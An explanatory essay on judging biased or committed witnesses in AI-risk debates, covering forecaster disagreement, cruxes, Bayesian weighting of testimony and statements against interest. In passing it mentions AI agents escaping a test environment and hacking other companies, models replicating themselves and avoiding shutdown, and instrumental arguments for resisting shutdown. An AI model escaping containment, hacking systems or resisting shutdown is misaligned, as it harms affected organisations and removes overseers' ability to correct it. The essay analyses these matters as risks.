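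Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering that AI might not care about people at all. Another used a version of the rule Yudkowsky had stated in 2007. This skeptic saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards, and realised that the forecast must already be too low. The skeptic raised it tenfold but still ended the project at one in a million.

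The skeptics moved more than the change in percentage points suggests. The odds implied by their median rose by about a fifth, while those implied by the concerned group's median fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4. Both changes were small compared with the remaining gap, since the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the skeptics'.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's summary of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents had written. Seven skeptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group. But some participants complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks.

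### Which questions would bring them closer?

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the danger. Nearly all the cruxes had to have an answer by 2030. A good crux has an uncertain answer that could change someone's estimate a lot. For example, an AI disaster that killed a million people would alarm almost anyone, but someone who is sure it won't happen by 2030 expects to learn nothing by waiting.

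Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because the two possibilities have to average out to her present view:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

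The researchers measure the size of a change from an old estimate *p* to a new one *q* as

*D* = *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

With logarithms to base 10, *D* is 0.00797 if AI shows these abilities and 0.00267 if it doesn't. The score of the crux is the average of the two, weighted by how likely Alice thinks each is:

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217 for Alice, so this crux would give her about 2% of the most she could learn. That would have made it one of the better questions for the concerned group.

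A separate score measures whether a crux would bring two people closer together. The crux that scored best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The researchers illustrated its effect with a typical pair, a skeptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael respectively.

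| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave this finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22.2%. The gap they should expect after learning the answer is therefore

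0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

which is only about 1 point smaller than before. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the crux removes about 5% of the disagreement.

Blake and Yael would move closer together only if AI failed to show the abilities, because Yael would then worry a little less. If AI did show them, both would worry more, but Yael's estimate would rise much further. The median skeptic would have reacted more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave AI only a 1% chance of showing the abilities. In 2026, agents escaped OpenAI's test environment and hacked other companies. This is relevant but doesn't settle the question, which requires evaluators to conclude that models have all three abilities.

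Many popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median skeptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematical problems by 2030, twice the median in the concerned group, but would not have changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe whether or not AI succeeded. For skeptics like these, the proofs that put Marcus on the defensive in 2026 have almost no bearing on whether AI will kill everyone.

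People are also unreliable judges of what would change their minds. When the concerned participants had about ten minutes to consider two AI disasters with rising death tolls, their median estimate of catastrophe if these happened was 37%. When they had about an hour for a version of the same question, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. They often said that particular new policies would make little difference to them, yet several lowered their estimates during the project when politicians began to take AI risk seriously. An advocate who names conditions for changing their mind is still more useful than one who doesn't, but they may react differently than they predicted if those conditions are met.

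### Why do they agree more about the next thousand years?

One participant suggested asking about a wider range of harms over a longer period. The new question covered extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, if caused by AI or people's misuse of it. The table gives the median estimates.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
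| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows do not add up exactly, because the median in each row can come from a different person.

The wider range of harms accounts for much of the agreement. Even before 2100, the concerned group's estimate for these harms is less than five times the skeptics', compared with more than 160 times for existential catastrophe. The longer period closes most of the remaining gap, because the skeptics expected most of the harm after 2100. The concerned group put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people before 2100 at 32%, while the skeptics put it at 1%, so the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

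Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% among the concerned and 90% among the skeptics. The skeptics therefore doubted the risk from AI rather than its eventual capabilities. They thought that the last few tasks would still need people, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that companies would be slow to adopt new systems. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected it in 2045. The skeptics were not complacent, however, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

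The agreement about the next thousand years should carry little weight as a forecast, since there is no evidence that anyone can predict technology that far ahead. But it suggests that the figures "20%" and "0.12%" may make the two sides seem to disagree more about whether AI is dangerous than they did.

### What did the participants think divided them?

The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and seldom follows a theory, and they thought human extinction would require many things to go wrong. The concerned group started from the fate of other species, many of which died out when more intelligent humans arrived. They thought people could survive alongside AI much more capable than themselves only if many things went right.

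Depending on the starting point, assumptions that look reasonable can produce very different estimates of the risk. If extinction requires six independent failures, each with a one-in-three chance, the risk is (1/3)⁶, or about 0.14%. If survival requires three independent successes, each with a 93% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. These results are close to the two groups' final medians, although the participants did not use these particular figures.

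The skeptic's answer is too low if one failure makes the next more likely, and the concerned participant's answer is too high if one safeguard can make up for the failure of another. Eight weeks of discussion gave participants little new evidence about which of these fits AI better.

The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to trust a multi-step theoretical argument, such as the claim that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics wanted to see an AI do this. Rosenberg and colleagues do not know why people differ, but mention training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. The participants' own explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because someone who wants to reject an argument can always set a higher standard of evidence for it.

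### Does a lasting disagreement need a public reputation?

Because the participants appear under aliases, readers can't count how many had defended their views in public. But superforecasters get that name for accurate forecasts on many subjects, and the institute chose these nine for their estimates and reasoning, not for campaigning against worries about AI. Most of them probably had no public position on AI to protect. If so, public commitment is not necessary for two groups to disagree this strongly after weeks of discussion.

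The concerned participants may have had more to lose, because some worked on AI safety and their careers depended partly on the danger being real. Yet six of them lowered their estimates, the opposite of what simple professional self-interest would predict. They may, however, have found it easy to attribute the good news to growing concern about the problem they worked on.

A milder kind of commitment could still have affected everyone. Participants gave an initial forecast and then had to justify it to people they knew disagreed. Tetlock and colleagues had found that people bolster their positions under these conditions. But the forum and calls also pushed participants to describe the other side fairly. Some participants spoke of a "risk-concerned team" and a "risk-skeptic team", so they may have felt some loyalty to their group. A comparison group that studied the same material without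 joining a side would have helped to measure any such effects.

Participants trusted their own side more. For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the median concerned participant's own estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. One skeptic explained that these researchers already thought so differently that their changing sides might not be a reason to follow them.

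Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants saw a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign of new evidence, though conformity could also explain it. In either case, a prominent defector may do little to persuade the other side. Bengio's alarm in 2023 would have had more influence on people who already respected his judgment about risk than on those who respected only his research.

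Opponents in other disputes don't often convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars asked said that an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% said it hadn't and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned their original theory, but often came to see the problem in a more nuanced way. These are self-reports, so they can't be compared directly with the forecasters' numbers.

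### How do people without a public position respond?

The research group AI Impacts polled members of the American public, most of whom presumably were not known as commentators on AI. In its main poll, it gave each of about 500 people one of eleven short arguments and asked them before and after how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. About 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, excluding responses to one deliberately irrelevant argument.

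That irrelevant argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. One participant called an argument quite compelling and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The movement was probably partly noise, and also depended on whether people answered with a slider, a text box or buttons. In a small early round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. The public may therefore respond to whichever side it has just read, but a single written argument changed most people's answers very little.

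A live event seems to have had a stronger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward.

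Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Describing this as a rise from 50% to 70% overstates the change. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 did not change theirs.

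| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed their estimates most, and their confidence in those estimates also rose most. The groups had begun with similar estimates, so the experts had about as much room to raise theirs. The experts may have heard Soares's arguments before and so had little reason to change their estimates again. The small fall among them could easily be chance, since only ten people described themselves as experts and two of them lowered their estimates.

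People who go to a talk with that title are not typical of the public, and half of this audience did not complete both surveys. There was no control group. In the AI Impacts poll, about a third of people changed their answers after reading one short argument, so some of the Harvard audience might have changed theirs after any talk, or none. But random changes should go in both directions, and at Harvard nearly five times as many people moved up as down. Some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, though the survey was anonymous. Kestin was also the moderator and Soares the speaker, and Soares campaigns for the conclusion the audience moved towards.

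The Harvard newcomers had no public position to defend, but they also knew less about the subject than the experts, so the survey cannot separate the effect of commitment from that of familiarity. A researcher could separate the two by showing new evidence to people who know the arguments equally well, only some of whom have taken a public position, and comparing how the two groups respond.

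## How much should a listener discount a committed witness?

Someone who has said the same thing about AI for ten years may have talked themselves into it. They may also have been just as sure before they started saying it, have a sound argument, or have seen nothing since that should change their mind. These look alike to a listener because in each case the person keeps saying the same thing.

The explanations do predict different things, although public statements alone are seldom enough to test them.

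| Explanation | Confidence before going public | Response to relevant news | What people with no stake conclude from the same material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-persuasion | Lower than now | Too small | Something milder |
| Selection effect | As high as now | Varies from person to person | Something milder |
| Sound argument | Could be either | In proportion to the news | Much the same |
| No relevant news | Could be either | None yet, but a real change when news comes | They haven't changed their minds either |

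Self-persuasion and selection can both help explain one person's certainty. A listener who only wants to know about AI often doesn't need to know which is at work, since either can fill a movement with people who are surer than the evidence warrants. The difference matters more to an organisation that wants to fix the problem, because giving spokespeople a rest from speaking might reduce self-persuasion but would not affect who applied for the job.

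A steady view can look like self-persuasion when it isn't. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that their forecasts had barely changed but that they felt somewhat more confident in them, because their model and evidence had improved. Self-persuasion would also produce growing confidence in an unchanged view. But the group changed its forecasts sharply when METR's report appeared three months later, so a lack of important news better explains why they had barely changed in August.

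### Testimony and argument

A speaker's bias weakens their testimony but not their arguments. If Yudkowsky says he is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, a listener who believes him is relying on his judgment. If he argues that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from avoiding shutdown, the listener can check the argument for flaws, and Yudkowsky's book sales don't affect whether it has any. The same goes for LeCun's argument that language models can't plan, whatever his company stands to gain from it.

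In practice, evaluating an argument is hard to separate from relying on testimony. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that a layperson often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. Most people can't judge for themselves how reinforcement learning shapes a model's goals, so when an argument includes a premise about this, they have to rely on testimony for it.

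Goldman suggests that laypeople can still learn from watching experts argue. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other repeatedly has none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that quick, polished answers are a poor sign of expertise, because skilled debaters give them whether or not they are right. This warning applies especially to career advocates, who have answered the usual objections many times. A listener would learn more from how they answer an objection they haven't heard before.

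Advocates also choose which arguments to present. A book in which every argument passes checking can still mislead if the author left out the best arguments on the other side. A listener can correct for this by reading an opponent, which is easier than estimating the author's bias.

### How far should testimony move a listener?

When listeners can't check an argument, Bayes' rule tells them how much weight to give the speaker's word. They need to ask how likely the speaker would be to make the statement if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Then

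odds after = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that developers will be unable to control the next generation of AI models. The table shows how three different witnesses who predict this should affect that estimate. The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for any real advocate.

| Witness | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Ratio | Listener's new estimate |
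|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repeat the claim almost regardless | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Would often have recanted if it were false | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 43% |
| Committed opponent who changes sides | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 71% |

For the witness who would often have recanted, for example, the calculation is

(0.2 × 0.90) / (0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%

The witness's confidence does not appear in the formula. Someone who says "99%" deserves more weight than someone who says "60%" only if they would have been less likely to say it had the claim been false.

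Discounting a witness means staying close to one's earlier estimate, not moving toward the opposite view. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* makes the same point about sources that are equally likely to report something whether it is true or false. Their reports should leave a listener's confidence unchanged. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that AI must be fairly safe because a campaigner warns of disaster, or to become alarmed because an investor is cheerful.

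With the same numbers, if the committed opponent does not change sides, the listener's estimate should fall only from 20% to 17%, because the opponent would probably have held firm even if the claim were true. If the witness who repeats the claim almost regardless of the evidence takes it back, the estimate should fall to 11%. Such reversals are very informative because committed people rarely make them.

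The result for the opponent depends heavily on the 0.02 probability of switching if the claim were false. For a commentator who has just taken a job with the other side, or who enjoys surprising people, that probability might be 0.10. The switch should then move the listener to 33%, compared with 71% in the table.

Listeners choose these numbers themselves, and they may not choose fairly. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) describes how people's existing beliefs affect which sources they consider reliable, and how those sources then confirm the beliefs. A listener who thinks fears of extinction are silly may decide that anyone who voices them is unreliable, and then listen only to people who agree. A listener can guard against this by picking numbers for a pause campaigner, then for a skeptic who has argued in public for as long and has as much to lose. If the numbers differ, the listener should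 be able to say why.

### Do ten witnesses count as ten?

If ten people each had a ratio of 3 and had reached their views independently, the listener could multiply the ratios to get 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which would raise a probability of 20% to near-certainty. Advocates seldom provide nearly this much evidence, because they read the same essays, attend the same events and persuade one another.

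Suppose one of the ten worked the question out, and the other nine would have agreed with that person whether or not the claim was true. Their agreement has a ratio of 1, so the listener should stay at 43%, the same as after hearing one witness. Goldman calls such people "non-discriminating reflectors". They don't have to agree with the leader every time. Someone who agrees 40% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the leader is right or wrong.

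Agreement from people who are only slightly independent can still add up, though. If each of the nine had a 95% chance of agreeing when the claim was true and an 80% chance when it was false, the listener should end up about 78% confident in it. But if ten people had formed their views separately and would each repeat them almost regardless of the truth, with a 95% chance if the claim was true and 90% if it was false, the listener should end up only 30% confident.

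A witness can be independent even after hearing someone else's reasons. Goldman gives the example of a person who considers objections the other had overlooked and agrees only after answering them. By this standard, people who wrote a book about AI catastrophe together count for little more than one witness, while a researcher who ran a separate experiment on whether models resist shutdown would count as another. Ten skeptics who learned their objections from Marcus's newsletter would together count for about as much as Marcus.

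Petitions have the same problem. Wiblin lists "Pacing the frontier", a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. More than 1,350 frontier AI employees have signed it, but they all endorsed one text, and some probably signed after colleagues did. The number shows that concern is widespread inside the labs, but it doesn't represent 1,350 separate investigations.

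### What makes a statement against interest believable?

A statement against interest harms the speaker's finances, reputation or alliances. American courts generally exclude second-hand reports of what someone said, but they allow some statements against interest when the speaker is unavailable. Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers statements so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. In an opinion on FindLaw, the Supreme Court reasons that even people who are "not especially honest" seldom incriminate themselves falsely.

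The US Supreme Court reads the hearsay exception for statements against interest narrowly, applying it only to the parts of a confession that damage the speaker. Listeners can do the same. If an engineer says that their company's models are dangerous and that a competitor's are worse, only the first claim goes against the company's interest.

The rule is about sincerity, and self-persuaded people are sincere. But people usually talk themselves into what they have been arguing, or what it suits them to believe. A statement that goes against both is unlikely to be a lie or the result of self-persuasion, though it can still be mistaken.

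In late November 2026, days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

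These statements go against the employees' financial interests, because a company that can't release its best products is worth less. They also concern how models behave in internal tests, which employees are well placed to know and outsiders could only guess.

The sources' testimony deserves less weight for several reasons. They were anonymous, so none of them risked much by speaking, and some did not work for either company. Both companies employ thousands of people, so a reporter could probably find two dozen worried ones even if most of their colleagues were calm. Those who spoke had also seen many of the same test results and discussed them with each other, so they aren't two dozen independent witnesses. And a company that keeps its best models for internal use may not lose by doing so if it can sell what those models produce.

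The timing of lab employees' concern makes it more credible. A source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the July attack on Hugging Face started a broader change in how people at the labs thought about safety. If so, employees became more worried after an alarming event, as people who respond to evidence would.

Jacob Coxon took a greater risk when he left Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote under his own name that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Fortune (2026). He gave up a job to say this, so the statement deserves more weight. If he repeats the warning for years, however, the repetitions will deserve less weight than the original, because by then his reputation will depend on it.

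Another Fortune (2026) report included the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff tend to own the most shares, so if the claim is true, they are concerned despite their financial interests. But the claim is one person's impression, and an anonymous staff survey would be better evidence.

### When is a warning good for business?

It is harder to tell whether a warning from an AI company goes against its interests, because the company has several. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to impress investors while assuring governments that their models were safe. When OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, it gave regulators a reason to worry, but also suggested to investors that the model was powerful.

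The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* discusses the companies' warnings alongside their larger models and plans to sell shares. The technology critic Paris Marx, quoted by Wennerberg, calls the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI products sound more capable and distracts from ordinary harms.

Marx's explanation fits some warnings better than others. "Our technology could transform the world, so regulate it carefully" is a good advertisement, while "We can't control our newest model" and "we should stop training" are poor ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Anthropic has always said that AI may be extremely dangerous, so this probably did him little harm at work, even though it sounds like a confession. Saying that the danger was negligible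 might have hurt him more among people who work on AI safety.

Among outsiders, a pause campaigner speaks against interest by saying that the danger has fallen, while a risk skeptic does so by saying that it has risen. Marcus was conceding something when he praised the Riemann proof, but not when he argued that the achievement would not generalise.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made a more detailed concession in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared their scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace they had described. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a more flattering 75%, or 84% using the median, but they thought this was a worse measure. They later raised the estimate to about 75% because more data had come in.

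A reversal can also be in the speaker's interest. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville withdraws his claim from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He discloses that he has been working with an AI forecasting company, which benefits if people believe him. He also cites tournament results that anyone can look up, so his interests hardly matter.

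### Can a biased witness be more accurate?

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, while error is the distance from the truth. A strongly biased person who knows a great deal can therefore come closer to the truth than an unbiased person who knows little.

Drug research shows how strongly a study's conclusions can be associated with its sponsor's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a favourable report sponsored by a drug company, but it doesn't show that the favourable reports were wrong, since companies might have sponsored studies mainly of their most promising drugs.

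In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders, who had the most to gain from high expectations, were only slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that a listener would have done well to expect in six to 18 months what the leaders expected in six.

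A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an earlier article by Todd, had recommended the opposite approach, which was to treat chief executives' statements as weak evidence and look to outside experts and superforecasters instead. The reader noted that Amodei had predicted something like AGI within two to three years, and was still giving the same estimate twenty months later. The reader was right that the leaders leaned towards optimism. But superforecasters in one survey gave AGI an even chance of arriving only by 2081, and on the questions that have since been answered, similar forecasters were further off than the leaders.

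The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI announced a result on one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He credits Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

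Company leaders may have forecast well because they had seen unreleased models, or they may have been lucky. People who always predict fast progress will look wise whenever progress is fast, and all of these forecasts depended on the same trend. Eighteen months of rapid progress is therefore closer to one test of the leaders' judgment than to dozens.

Worried outsiders also forecast AI capabilities fairly well. Epoch AI analysed predictions for 2025 by 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a difficult mathematics test was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They underestimated the combined annual revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of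 Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did, perhaps because they think about AI risk much more than most people do.

These results concern what AI can do and how fast it spreads, not how dangerous it is. A chief executive has an interest in being confident about what AI can do, and usually about the company's ability to control it. Events can correct mistaken confidence about capabilities within months, as they did for the forecasters Todd scored, but may not correct mistaken confidence about control until it is too late. Superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress may still be right that it won't cause extinction, but anyone who gave a low estimate of that risk because they expected slow progress should raise it.

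### How could researchers measure the effect?

Nobody has measured how much public advocacy changes what people privately believe about AI. A study could do this by recruiting lab employees, campaigners and skeptics who are willing to write articles, give interviews and debate under their own names. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to start at once and half to wait six months. Unlike the students and debaters in earlier experiments, participants would argue for their own views, as advocates do.

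Participants would make private forecasts before the media work began and again after one, three and six months. The researchers would pay them for accuracy on questions that could be settled within a year or two, such as whether AI agents would cause a serious security breach. They could also record each participant's P(doom), though they could not pay for its accuracy. Finally, they could show everyone the same new safety report and see whether the people with media work responded to it less.

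Preparing for an interview also teaches people things, so the half who were waiting should study the same material and write a private memo. A difference between the groups would then come from public advocacy rather than reading. Forecasts by AI systems might help to estimate how much the news itself should have changed people's minds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that such systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that it is unsettled how well they answer conditional ones ("if this happens, how likely is that?"). Because AI companies build the underlying models, it would also be odd to rely on these systems for a neutral estimate of AI's dangers.

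The study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is roughly the gap between debaters on opposite sides. Adjusting for people's first forecasts could reduce this to about 90 per group if those forecasts strongly predicted their later ones (a correlation of 0.8). With the same adjustment, testing whether the effect differed by that amount between insiders and outsiders would take about 180 people in each of four groups, or 720 in all.

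Recruiting 720 people willing to argue about AI in public would be difficult. Labs might forbid their employees to take part, and well-known advocates would not stay silent for six months. The study's results would therefore apply mainly to newcomers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel might be a good place to start, since it already collects repeated forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Researchers could also use the panel to check whether members' forecasts changed after they began to appear in the media, though without random assignment, selection effects would remain.

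### What can predictions and bets reveal until then?

Listeners can roughly estimate the ratio in the calculation above from a commentator's dated predictions. Suppose she predicted whether each of 20 events would happen, and ten of them did. If she predicted nine of the ten that happened, and wrongly predicted three of the ten that didn't, her ratio is 0.90/0.30, or 3. If she predicted nine from each group, her ratio is 1 and her predictions are uninformative, even though she can truthfully say that she foresaw 90% of what happened. Listeners therefore need to know which of her predictions failed as well as which succeeded.

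Goldman uses an eclipse to explain why track records help people who are not experts. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether it happens. Non-experts can also check the best predictions about AI. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities at least equal to those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* described what this would mean in practice and why its author was skeptical. The deadline is now close, and Anthropic could still argue about what counts as "most disciplines", but because a critic wrote down a standard in advance, it will be harder for either side to change it.

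Bets add a cost for being wrong, and their odds limit what each person could reasonably believe. The limit may be loose, as in Marcus's bet with Brundage, which a mild skeptic could have accepted. The sums are also usually small beside the value of a public reputation, so someone might lose a few thousand dollars without regret if the bet kept them in the news. How the loser behaves after paying is more informative. Listeners have reason to give the loser's next statement more weight if the loser revises the view behind the bet, and less if the loser explains that nothing important has changed.
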